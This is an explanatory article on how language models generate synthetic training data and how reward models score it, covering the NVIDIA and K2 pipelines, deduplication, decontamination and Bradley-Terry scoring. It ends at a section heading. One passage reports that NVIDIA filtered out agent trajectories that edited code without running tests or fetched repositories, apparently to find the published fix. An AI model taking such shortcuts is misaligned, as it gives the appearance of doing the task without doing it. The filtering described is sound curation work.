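# Synthetic training data from language models: how reward models rank it and whether it improves the models trained on it

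## What is synthetic training data, and where is it used?

Synthetic training data is text that a language model wrote or rewrote, wholly or in part, and that developers use to train a language model. It can be a worked solution to an algebra problem, an encyclopedia article rewritten as questions and answers, a chat between an assistant and an imaginary customer, or the log of a program searching for a bug. Researchers call the model that writes the text the generator (in some papers, the teacher) and the model that trains on it the student. The two may come from different companies, or they may be the same model at two points in its development.

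Early language models learned almost entirely from text written by people. Developers now add model-written text at every stage of training, and in the largest projects it totals trillions of words. The models that generate this text make mistakes, and they produce it much faster than anyone can read it. Developers therefore often use another model, called a reward model, to give each response a score that estimates its quality. They use the scores to help decide which responses to include in the training set.

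### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model works through a very large body of text, predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word) at each position. Training then adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. NVIDIA reported in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) that it pretrained the model of that name on 20 trillion tokens. That is roughly 16 trillion words, using the rule of thumb of 0.8 English words per token from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research group Epoch AI. Web pages are the largest component of such a corpus, and code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages make up much of the rest. The resulting base model has most of the finished system's knowledge, but when a user wants an answer, it tends to continue the text instead.

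Language models produce pretraining text by rewriting existing documents or composing new ones. Web text that NVIDIA had either filtered for quality or generated with models made up about 49% of the tokens in the first phase of Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining and about 38% in the second. These percentages include both kinds of text, so they don't show how much was synthetic. NVIDIA also used models to write 5.4 million summaries of court cases, as well as quiz questions based on factual statements from encyclopedia articles.

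Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the base model to respond to prompts by training it to reproduce example responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, but for the earlier model described in *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), NVIDIA counted prediction errors only on the assistant's side of each conversation. People can write the example responses, but increasingly models do it. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA built a set of about 370,000 conversations by having DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, carry out tasks at a computer's command line.

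Preference tuning trains a model on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a better response (chosen) and a worse one (rejected). A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), keeps a frozen copy of the model from the end of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For each pair, DPO measures how much the probability of each response has changed relative to the frozen copy. It then trains the model to increase the difference between the chosen response's change and the rejected response's change. A model can write both responses and another model can decide which is better, so a pair may involve no direct human judgment.

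In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts instead of copying responses supplied to it, so the training text is written by the model. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which released a family of six open models in November 2026, describes the process in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The model acts in an environment, such as a search engine or a sealed-off computer, a program scores the outcome, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. In an older variant, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model supplies the score. Models can also write the tasks. The K2 Team's pipeline produced roughly 64,000 coding tasks with automatic tests from code changes that programmers had proposed on GitHub, and the team used 38,000 of them for training.

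Developers call all training after pretraining "post-training"; NVIDIA's 2024 report calls it "alignment". The stages have since become less distinct. NVIDIA now includes SFT-style questions and answers in pretraining, and the K2 Team adds records of software agents at work well before post-training begins. *It's All Training* (2026) introduces SYNTH, an open corpus made entirely of synthetic text and meant to cover the whole curriculum in a single stage.

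### One prompt, three answers

Developers choose among a generator's outputs. Suppose a prompt asks for an email to a landlord about a broken heater, in under 100 words, and the generator writes three. The first is short, says the heater is broken and asks for a repair date. The second is warm and thorough and cites tenancy law, but runs to 150 words. The third is short and polite but complains about a dripping tap instead.

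A verifier is a program or answer key that checks a response objectively. Here it would count words and reject the long email. It would pass the email about the tap, because a word count doesn't check whether the email is about a heater.

A reward model, trained on examples of good and bad responses, takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. It might give the short heater email 4.1, the long one 4.3 and the tap email 1.5. Some reward models return an attribute score for each of several qualities. NVIDIA's reward model for Nemotron-4 340B rates helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and a weighted sum can combine these scores into one number.

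An LLM judge is a general language model with no special training in grading. The developer prompts it to grade the emails or to choose the better of two. Such judges can favor a response because of its position in the prompt, so NVIDIA ran its judge twice on each pair, with the order swapped, and kept only the pairs where it preferred the same response both times.

Based on these checks, the developer would probably keep the short heater email as an SFT example. They could also use it as the chosen response in a preference pair, with the tap email as the rejected one. If the developer had relied only on the reward score, they would have chosen the long email, even though it breaks the one rule in the prompt.

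NVIDIA used all of these checks in its 2024 pipeline. Mathematics problems came with known answers, and a Python program could test whether a response followed a formatting instruction. Most prompts have no objective answer, so for those NVIDIA first used an LLM judge and later its reward model.

### Why developers use model-written text

Cost is the most obvious reason to use synthetic data. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put a human-labeled preference example at about $1.30. Their own synthetic examples, for which an 8-billion-parameter generator wrote the responses and a larger model judged them, cost about 1 cent each for general helpfulness and 2 cents for summarization. The human figure is a rough estimate. They divided what one research project paid its crowdworkers, at least $60,000, by the number of examples produced, and used the low end of the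 resulting range. Expert annotators in law or medicine would presumably cost much more. But a human example costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic helpfulness example, so synthetic data would still be cheaper even if the human estimate were far off.

For pretraining, the problem is instead the finite supply of human text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. A 20-trillion-token run is well short of that stock, but the estimate already allows for training on the same text several times, and much of the remaining text is harder to collect. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) note that open web datasets already cover most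 of the web that crawlers can reach. They describe a shift from gathering more text to improving existing text, first by filtering it and now by rewriting it.

Developers who generate prompts can also choose the mix, instead of relying on whatever real users happened to ask. For Nemotron-4 340B, NVIDIA assembled 3,000 topics, along with about 12,000 keywords from Python programming and 17,000 from mathematics, and had a generator write questions around them. It also added format requirements, such as a fixed number of paragraphs, that a program could check afterward.

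Control over the content of training data matters most where there is little human text. People publish finished proofs and working code far more often than the false starts behind them, but a model learning to reason step by step needs examples of the steps. The K2 Team therefore generated written-out reasoning for 250 million mathematics problems and created 259 million programming tasks. The team hoped that a base model trained on a broader range of examples would respond better to post-training.

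### A short history

Accounts of synthetic instruction data usually start with *Self-Instruct* (2022), which used 175 handwritten tasks as examples from which a language model produced many more. In 2023, Stanford researchers applied the method with a stronger generator to train a small assistant called Alpaca. That same year, Microsoft's small phi models extended the use of synthetic data to pretraining, learning partly from textbook-like synthetic text. *It's All Training* credits the phi series with the intuition that developers can adjust the quality of data and how easily a model learns from it, as well as model size and the number of tokens.

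In 2024, NVIDIA openly released its whole pipeline for Nemotron-4 340B, including the reward model, and stated that over 98% of the data in its alignment process was synthetic. The process used about 20,000 human-annotated examples, 10,000 for SFT and 10,000 (the HelpSteer2 dataset) for training the reward model and for preference tuning. The training sets were much larger, with about 800,000 coding examples and 200,000 general ones for SFT, followed by preference sets of 160,000 and 300,000 pairs.

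The human examples had somewhat more influence than the 98% figure suggests, because NVIDIA trained its reward model on HelpSteer2 and then used that model to rank most of the synthetic preference pairs. About 10,000 human-annotated examples thus set the standard for hundreds of thousands of comparisons that no person made. This is efficient if the reward model generalizes well, but any bias it has learned, such as favoring long answers, spreads through the whole set.

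Pretraining corpora grew in parallel, mostly through rephrasing, in which a model rewrites an existing document in another form while keeping its content. According to Niklaus and colleagues, the developers of Nemotron-CC, a 2025 corpus, rephrased two trillion tokens. Niklaus's group released its own open rephrased dataset, FinePhrase, with 486 billion tokens, in April 2026. Commercial efforts are larger. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes over 8 trillion tokens generated by the data company DatologyAI, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text. Arcee trained its model on a total of 17 trillion tokens. In November 2026 the K2 Team reported using about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in pretraining, close to half of the 22-trillion-token corpus that four of its six models share.

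### Score and benefit

Anyone who builds a training set this way assumes that the reward model gives better responses higher scores and that the data will improve the student model. The only way to check the second assumption is to train a model on the data and test it.

How highly a reward model scores synthetic text and how much that text improves a model trained on it are better treated as separate questions. The K2 Team left most of its synthetic pretraining text unverified. It removed responses that broke off early or fell into loops, but it did not check the mathematics solutions against reference answers or run the generated code. *K2-Horizon* argued that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of sound steps and notation, and that discarding it would make the corpus less varied. If that is right, text that a strict verifier would reject can still improve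 a model. A generator may also produce responses that each deserve a high score but are so alike that, after the first thousand, another adds almost nothing to training. When this kind of loss of variety is repeated over several generations of models, it is one form of what researchers call model collapse.

In 2026, opinion was still divided on whether synthetic data improves the models trained on it, at least in pretraining. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, the researchers found no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for a shortage of real data at that stage, but they accepted that mixing the two can speed up training considerably. The K2 Team's models, released later that year, compete with strong open models of their size, so a model can clearly be capable even when a very large share of its training corpus is synthetic. It is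 harder to say how much the synthetic half contributed to that capability, because the models also differ from their rivals in design, in post-training and in the human text they learned from.

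## How do language models generate training data at scale?

Developers generate training data by sending a language model many variations of a request, usually inserting a different topic, document or fictional person each time. If they sent the same request 100,000 times, many of the outputs would be near-duplicates, which add little to training. They then delete any near-duplicates that remain, along with anything that matches the tests they plan to run on the model being trained.

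### Why repeated requests produce near-duplicates

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Repeating a request doesn't change the probabilities. If a model has an 80% chance of comparing time to a river when asked for a metaphor about time, 10,000 requests will produce around 8,000 river comparisons. Developers can raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens come up more often, but at high settings the text tends to become incoherent.

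*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured this repetition by collecting 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. Each response was converted into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two embeddings that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests. Using several models to generate the data would reduce repetition only a little, because responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

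Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to unrelated requests set too low a baseline for similarity, since any two answers to the same request share a subject and a format. They instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition was still present under the stricter comparison.

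Schaeffer's group also labeled what each answer compared time to, and 80.5% of 750 metaphors from 15 newer models used a river. People have used that image since Heraclitus, and nobody knows whether they would use it less often than the models do. The group tried to collect human answers from crowdworkers but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions. The human rate hardly matters to someone building a dataset, because a set in which about 80% of the metaphors use the same image is repetitive either way.

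The finished assistants that developers like to use as generators may produce less varied text than base models. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites a finding by West and Potts that aligned models do worse than base models on tasks that need unpredictable output, although later work found that preference-tuned models can do better when quality is also measured. It also cites evidence that student models inherit and amplify a generator's lack of variety. Research summarized in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) found that each further essay adds less variety to a growing collection, and that the decline is steeper for model-written essays than for human ones.

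Asking for originality makes the answers somewhat more varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the effective number of ideas, a count that gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference within statistical noise. Such instructions seem to spread answers across the same ideas more than they add new ones, so most pipelines also change the content of the request.

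### Seeding the prompts

A seed is content that a developer adds to a request to vary what the model writes about. In *Self-Instruct*, the seeds were earlier tasks. The developers showed the model eight instructions at a time, six from the 175 handwritten tasks and two that the model had written in previous rounds, and asked for more. They kept a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing one was below 0.7. ROUGE-L scores two texts by the longest sequence of words that they share in the same order. The model then wrote an input and an answer for each instruction. For classification tasks, it wrote the label before the input, because otherwise its inputs tended to fit a single label. In a grammar-error task, for instance, it usually wrote grammatical sentences.

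The process produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples. One of the researchers checked 200 examples by hand and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable, and only 54% of the examples were sound in every part. The generator was GPT-3, which is weak by current standards, but the errors were mostly in the answers, and varying the prompts does not correct those.

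Evol-Instruct, introduced in 2023, mutates existing prompts. A model rewrites an instruction as a harder one, for example by adding a constraint or requiring more steps of reasoning, or it writes a new instruction in the same field. "Sort this list" might become "sort this list without a built-in function, keeping equal items in their original order". The resulting prompts are then mutated in the next round. NVIDIA combined such mutations with Self-Instruct in a method called Genetic Instruct. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* describes this method as the source of its 800,000 coding examples. It started with a few good examples, and a language model judged each new problem and solution. Those that passed were added to the population of examples used to generate more, and several populations grew in parallel.

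The billions of documents on the web are another source of seeds. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) treated each web document as a response and had a model write the instruction it would answer. For example, a page on pruning apple trees might be paired with the prompt "How should I prune an old apple tree?" The model then selected the best pairs for training. Only the prompts are synthetic, so the responses vary as much as the human writing they come from.

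Persona-based prompting gives the generator a description of a person and asks for something that person might want. A nurse calculating doses and a carpenter cutting rafters should lead to different mathematics problems. Early persona collections came from web text. NVIDIA based its collection, Nemotron-Personas, on census and administrative statistics so that the mix of people resembles a real population. According to *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's data-generation software, the Japanese company NTT DATA used these personas to expand 450 legal examples into more than 138,000. Training on the expanded set raised a model's question-answering accuracy from 15.3% to 79.3%, though this result doesn't show how much the personas contributed. *DeepPersona* (2025) warns that synthetic personas are often shallow and less varied than real people, with a few traits or a brief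 template instead of a life history.

*Magpie* (2024) describes a way to generate training data without seeds. Chat models learn from conversations in a fixed template, with special markers before and after the user's message. If a developer gives a chat model only the marker that opens the user's turn, the model writes a user's question, because that is what normally follows. The developer then adds the marker for the assistant's turn, and the same model writes an answer. The request is identical every time, but it is almost empty, so the range of likely continuations is far wider than for a request about time. However, the developer gives up control over the topics.

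### The Nemotron-4 340B pipeline

NVIDIA combined several of these methods in 2024 and published the prompts it used, so its pipeline is a good one to follow in detail. It generated the prompts with Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral.

NVIDIA asked the generator for broad topics covering daily life, the world and science, giving food and technology as examples. It then asked for subtopics of each topic. Together with some topics that NVIDIA staff had collected by hand, these made a total of 3,000.

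The generator wrote open questions about each topic, but they were usually very short, so NVIDIA had it revise each one into several versions, each two to four sentences long, for example by adding background or a length requirement. "Why does bread rise?" might become a question from a home baker whose loaves stay flat in winter. NVIDIA left the counts blank in its published prompts, but 3,000 topics would yield 150,000 prompts if the generator wrote ten questions per topic and revised each five times.

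For writing tasks, each request paired a topic with a type of document, such as a newsletter or an essay, and the generator again revised the result to add requirements. NVIDIA also took passages from C4, a public collection of web pages, and had the generator write questions or tasks about each.

**Mathematics and code.** General topics would produce few problems about lambda functions or long division, so NVIDIA collected keywords for both fields. It asked the generator for topics and subtopics and had it pick out relevant Wikipedia entries. It also extracted frequent terms from the Python code in its pretraining data and added mathematical terms by hand. This gave 12,000 Python and 17,000 mathematics keywords. The generator wrote problems for each keyword, with separate prompts for beginner, intermediate and advanced Python.

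**Checkable instructions.** NVIDIA filled in randomly chosen templates to create format requirements that a program could check, then added them to some of the prompts. In longer conversations, some requirements applied to every later answer, and others required the assistant to revise its previous answer.

Each of NVIDIA's SFT conversations had three turns, and one model wrote both sides. After answering the first prompt as the assistant, the model received the conversation so far with an instruction to write the user's next message. NVIDIA used three versions of this instruction, which asked for an ordinary follow-up, a complex one, or a short and critical one with a realistic tone. Without an explicit personality, the model didn't behave enough like a user. NVIDIA also removed pleasantries such as "Thank you for", which real users rarely type. The model always chose the most probable token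 for these conversations, so all of the variety had to come from the prompts.

The reward model then removed the conversations that scored below a threshold. NVIDIA has since made its simulated users more elaborate. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, staff wrote conversation strategies for them, such as challenging an assumption or applying an answer to a new situation. Some of the resulting conversations contain deliberately mediocre answers in the earlier turns. The student model is trained only on the final answer, so it learns to recover from a poor start without learning to imitate the mediocre answers.

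### Were the prompts as hard as real ones?

In the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, NVIDIA concluded that its synthetic prompts were easier on average than those of real users. Mixtral answered the synthetic prompts and prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots, and NVIDIA's reward model scored the answers for helpfulness. The average score was higher on the synthetic single-turn prompts. NVIDIA reasoned that simpler prompts are easier to answer helpfully.

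This is indirect evidence. Mixtral wrote the synthetic prompts, and a model may find its own questions unusually easy to answer. People also send chatbots vague or garbled messages, and answers to those can score low even when the task isn't difficult. But the conclusion is plausible, since NVIDIA had to add a revision step just to get questions of more than a few words. NVIDIA also mixed LMSYS prompts into both the SFT and the preference data. It left potentially unsafe prompts out of the SFT set but kept them in the preference set, where the model could learn to tell safe responses from unsafe ones.

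### Generating data for agents

An agent works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a booking system and reacting to the results. Its training examples are trajectories, which are complete records of its actions and the tools' responses. A generator can't produce a trajectory from a single prompt because each step depends on the result of the last, so something has to simulate the user and the tools.

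NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a pipeline with six stages for customer-service agents:

1. A model invents business domains and repeatedly divides them into specialized subdomains.
2. A model writes a customer-service policy for each domain and the tools that an agent would need, then revises them. An LLM judge removes weak ones. An airline's policy might allow free changes within 24 hours of booking.
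3. A model creates customers, each with a personality, a background and a request. One might have booked 26 hours ago and want a free change anyway.
4. Models play the agent, the customer and the software environment. They run each scenario 16 times.
5. An LLM judge checks whether each run reached the right outcome and whether the steps along the way were acceptable.
6. NVIDIA keeps the successful runs but drops any scenario in which all 16 succeeded or all 16 failed.

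If every run of a scenario failed, there is no successful run to keep, so the last rule mainly removes tasks that were too easy. NVIDIA's process produced 279,116 conversations in 838 domains, compared with 15,588 conversations in five domains for the earlier Nemotron 3 Nano. The number of domains grew about 168-fold and the number of conversations only about 18-fold, so the average number of conversations per domain fell from about 3,100 to about 330.

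A second pipeline covers general tool use. A model playing the user receives a set of tools and one of the census-based personas, and invents a task that suits both. Another model attempts the task, and a third simulates the tools' replies, using a rubric that helps it recognize faulty calls and return errors. NVIDIA produced 1.5 million trajectories this way and checked them with LLM judges and a rule-based test of the tool calls. Simulated tools are inexpensive to run and never go offline. But the checks can only show that a reply was plausible, so a model trained on these trajectories could learn incorrect patterns of how real systems behave.

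Other pipelines use real tools or facts. To create search questions, NVIDIA started from a well-connected entry in Wikidata, a public database of linked facts, and followed four to eight random links to another entry, which became the answer. A model turned the path into a question and then rewrote it to hide the intermediate steps. An agent answered the question using live web searches, making 12 tool calls on average. Because the answer is chosen from Wikidata before the question is written, the pipeline does not rely only on the generator for facts.

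In real software environments, an agent can succeed in a way that the student model shouldn't copy. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA discarded software-repair trajectories in which the agent edited code without ever running tests, spent most of its time reading files, or cycled endlessly between edits and tests. It also rejected patches with leftover debugging commands, and it rejected runs that used certain version-control operations, such as fetching or cloning, presumably because an agent could use those operations to find the published fix.

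The most recent methods appear in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), which accompanied the models of October 2026. NVIDIA generated data in two ways to train an agent for financial research. In the first, a model wrote analyst-style questions from excerpts of companies' regulatory filings, and NVIDIA used repeated sampling and voting to check whether each question had a reliable answer. In the second, NVIDIA compared its questions with the categories of an existing finance benchmark to find gaps, then filled them by varying how the source documents related to each other, for instance by company or reporting period. Strong models solved the validated questions using the same tools the student would have in training and evaluation. NVIDIA used each question's measured difficulty to assign it to SFT or reinforcement learning.

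NVIDIA also added 14,169 trajectories in which an agent examines videos by writing and running Python code. It kept a trajectory only if the answer matched a reference answer and the required tools had run successfully. Agent traces now also enter training before supervised fine-tuning, where they make up 10% of a 65-billion-token stage on software engineering. The student learns to predict only the agent's turns in those traces, not the tools' replies. NVIDIA kept the share small because it wanted that stage to consist mostly of natural data, such as whole code repositories and the discussions around real bug fixes.

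### Removing duplicates

Seeding reduces repetition but doesn't eliminate it, because two seeds can easily lead to the same question. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) offer three deduplication methods in CuratorKIT, an open-source library for preparing training data.

The simplest deduplication method removes exact copies. The software standardizes each example's text and computes a hash, a short code that is the same for identical texts and almost certainly different for any others, then keeps one example per hash. This method misses copies that differ by even one word.

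MinHash finds texts that are nearly the same. CuratorKIT breaks each text into overlapping sequences of three characters, and the similarity of two texts is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. Comparing every pair would take too long, since a million examples make about 500 billion pairs. MinHash instead reduces each text to a short list of numbers, constructed so that the chance of two texts matching at any one position equals their similarity, *s*. The software divides the list into *b* bands of *r* numbers and compares only texts that agree on an entire band. The chance that a pair agrees on at least one is

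1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.

With nine bands of 14 numbers, a pair with a similarity of 0.95 has a 99.8% chance of being compared, and a pair with a similarity of 0.6 has less than a 1% chance. CuratorKIT sets the bands automatically to suit the chosen threshold, which is 0.85 by default.

Neither method would detect that "write a poem about the sea" and "compose some verses on the ocean" are the same task. To find such duplicates, CuratorKIT compares embeddings, and its example configuration treats two texts as duplicates if their similarity is above 0.92. It also saves the embeddings so that later runs don't add examples that earlier runs already produced. The threshold has to be high because at 0.8, judging by the pairs that Schaeffer and colleagues measured, a filter would flag between a fifth and a third of the pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, though the exact figure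 would depend on the embedding model.

### Keeping benchmark questions out

Developers also remove training examples that match questions in the benchmarks they will use to test the student, a step called decontamination. Otherwise, the student could score well by recalling answers it saw in training. Synthetic data can contain benchmark questions even if no one put them into the pipeline, because a generator that memorized a benchmark during its own pretraining can reproduce them.

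The usual check for contamination looks for long runs of words shared by a training example and a test question. It catches copies, but it can miss a question that a model has translated or reworded. NVIDIA reports in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* that it decontaminated every source in its software-engineering stage against SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, which test agents on repairing code and using a command line.

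It is hard to decide how closely training data may imitate a test without copying it. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA generated pretraining questions from the training portions of many public datasets, but not the test portions. In a trial on another Nemotron model, adding these questions raised the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9, while the average mathematics score rose only from 87.6 to 87.9. The trial doesn't show whether the model learned some science or became better at questions in that format.

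The same doubt applies to the format instructions in the Nemotron-4 pipeline. NVIDIA took the templates for these instructions from the 2023 paper that introduced IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions, and later tested the finished model on IFEval. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, the share of prompts on which the model met every requirement rose from 46.4% after the first stage of SFT to 79.9% at the end. Training on the types of instruction that IFEval tests could account for part of that rise, even if the training set contained none of IFEval's prompts.

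## How does a reward model score a response?

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. At every token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, that encodes the text up to that point. The model's last layer normally turns the hidden state into a probability for each possible next token. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a much smaller one, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. They apply this layer once, at the end of the response, where the hidden state encodes both the prompt and the whole response. Computing the score takes about as much work as generating a single token.

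Training then sets the new weights and adjusts the rest of the model to fit human judgments. These judgments can be choices between two responses or ratings of each response on a scale, and the type of judgment affects what the scores mean. A newer design keeps the original last layer so the model can write an assessment before it gives a score.

### Learning from choices

A preference pair contains no scores, only a winner and a loser. To get scores from such data, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by the results of their matches. It gives each competitor a strength, *r*, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

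*P*(A beats B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))] = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)),

where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)). Equal strengths give A a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%.

In reward modeling, the competitors are two responses to the same prompt, and their strengths are the reward model's scores. Suppose a model trained this way gave the three landlord emails the scores used earlier: 4.3 for the long one, 4.1 for the short one and 1.5 for the one about the tap. By this formula, people would choose the long email over the short one only 55% of the time, but the short one over the tap email 93% of the time.

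Training makes the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. For a prompt *x*, a chosen response *a* and a rejected response *b*, the loss is

−log σ(*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*)).

The loss is 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3 points, 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.31 when the chosen response is 1 point behind. Each training step raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, most strongly for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

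Only the difference between two scores appears in the loss. Suppose a second reward model gives the same scores plus an extra amount, *f*(*x*), that depends on the prompt alone. The difference between its scores is

[*r*(*x*, *a*) + *f*(*x*)] − [*r*(*x*, *b*) + *f*(*x*)] = *r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*).

The extra amount cancels, whatever *f* is, so both models have the same loss. A reward model could add 5 points to every answer about tax law and subtract 5 from every answer about cooking without changing its loss. A response that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another, as *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out.

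The scores don't have a fixed range. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that its best Bradley-Terry model gave scores between −33.50 and 2.65 on one benchmark. A score of −3 from that model would be impossible to interpret without the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

Developers could determine the offset by asking people to compare responses to different prompts, because *f* would no longer cancel. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that comparing only responses to the same prompt has no inherent advantage, and that comparisons across prompts should train better reward models. But an annotator might struggle to say whether a sonnet answers its prompt better than a response to a tax question answers that question.

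According to Sun and colleagues, the formula describes human choices only if each response has a fixed true value, and each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias and picks whichever response looks better to them. The difference between an annotator's biases on two responses must also follow the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve. These assumptions put all responses on a single scale, so the formula can't represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also can't distinguish people who are nearly indifferent between two emails from people split into two groups with strong, opposite preferences.

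Another difficulty is that the data is sparse. On a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons. Each model took part in about 26,000, enough to estimate its strength directly. In a preference dataset, each response typically takes part in only one comparison. A reward model can cope with this because it learns which features of a text go with winning, rather than estimating each response separately, so it can score a response that nobody has compared with anything.

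Sun and colleagues add that selecting good responses requires only ranking them in the right order. Any score that rises with true quality is enough, so developers could also train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison.

Annotators can often say how much better one response is, but the basic loss doesn't use this information. For the HelpSteer2 preference data, they marked the better response as slightly better (*m* = 1), better (2) or much better (3). Wang and colleagues tested two ways of using *m*. One subtracts *m* from the difference in scores, so that a much better response needs a larger lead. The other multiplies the loss by *m*, so that a pair marked 3 counts as if it appeared three times in the data. On RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models score the better of two responses higher, multiplying raised accuracy from 91.5% to 92.7%, and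 subtracting made no difference.

### Predicting ratings

A choice between two responses doesn't show why the chosen one was better. If the chosen responses tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to reward length. To address this, NVIDIA researchers asked annotators to rate several qualities separately. *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) described the approach and introduced the first of three related datasets.

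An earlier volunteer project, Open Assistant, had collected ratings of creativity and humor, qualities that can make a business letter worse. Wang and colleagues looked for qualities that matter in most tasks. They chose correctness and coherence because users need both to trust an answer. They added complexity because people tend to trust experts, and verbosity because people often prefer detailed answers. Annotators also rated helpfulness, as a measure of overall quality. The researchers did not consider the list complete.

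HelpSteer2, the 2024 successor, uses the same five attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 4. Its guidelines define them as follows:

| Attribute | What annotators rate | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Overall usefulness for the request | Misses the point entirely | Does what the user wanted in full |
| Correctness | Accuracy and completeness | All wrong, or the wrong task | Accurate, with nothing necessary missing |
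| Coherence | Clarity and self-consistency | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout |
| Complexity | Vocabulary and sentence structure | Simple enough for children | Professional language of an expert |
| Verbosity | Length and detail relative to the prompt | As concise as possible | Very long or wordy for what the prompt asks |

Helpfulness and correctness overlap much more in these definitions than their names suggest, so a response that leaves out something the user asked for loses points on both. The definition of complexity has changed since 2023, when *HELPSTEER* defined it as intellectual depth. The later guidelines mostly concern language, so a profound idea in plain words could receive a low complexity rating.

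One example in the guidelines is a "Yes or No" question about whether a paragraph about a pop song contains any religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 0 for complexity and verbosity. The same answer written as a full sentence gets the same ratings for correctness and coherence, but 3 for helpfulness, 1 for complexity and 2 for verbosity. Another example is a request for ways to prevent and treat eczema. If the answer is that a tainted soul causes the disease, it gets 0 for correctness but 3 for coherence, since it is easy to follow.

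The reward model has the same basic design as a Bradley-Terry model, except that its last layer computes five weighted sums of the hidden state instead of one. Training minimizes the squared error between these five outputs and the human ratings:

(1/5) × Σ (predicted rating − human rating)², summed over the five attributes.

If the model predicts 3.5 for helpfulness where the annotators gave 3, that attribute adds 0.25 to the sum. An error of 2 points adds 4, so large mistakes count for much more than small ones. NVIDIA used this kind of training, called regression, to build the Nemotron-4 340B reward model. The released version returns nine numbers, but developers can ignore the first four, which remain only for compatibility with the 2023 software.

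A reward model trained by regression isn't free to add an arbitrary amount to all its scores for a prompt, because each level of the rating scale has a definition. If the annotators gave an answer 3 and the model gives it 8, the loss is large regardless of how the model scores other answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that a response rated 4 on one prompt is better than a response rated 2 on another. This is largely right, but the ratings are not completely absolute. Annotators rated the two responses to each prompt one after the other, so that the gap between the ratings would reflect the gap in quality. A mediocre answer may have received a slightly generous rating if it was paired with a terrible one.

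Regression and Bradley-Terry models are about equally accurate when they are trained on the same responses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators rated responses and also chose between them. A regression model trained on the helpfulness ratings reached 93.0% on RewardBench, and the best Bradley-Terry model trained only on the choices reached 92.7%. Training on ratings and then on choices gave 93.7%, probably because choices capture finer distinctions. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

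### Where the ratings came from

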